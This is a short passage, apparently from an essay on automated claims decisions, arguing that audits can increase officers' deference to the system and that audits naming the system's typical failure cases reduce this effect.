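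Audits can also make defensive deference worse. Once auditors have approved the system, an officer who follows it and wrongly refuses a claim has an even better excuse. If this halves the blame for wrongly following from 2 to 1 in the model, the officer will override only when more than 89% sure the system is wrong, instead of 80%. An audit report is less likely to have this effect if it specifies the kinds of claim on which the system often fails, because an officer who refused such a claim without addressing the doctor's letter could not easily use the audit as an excuse.
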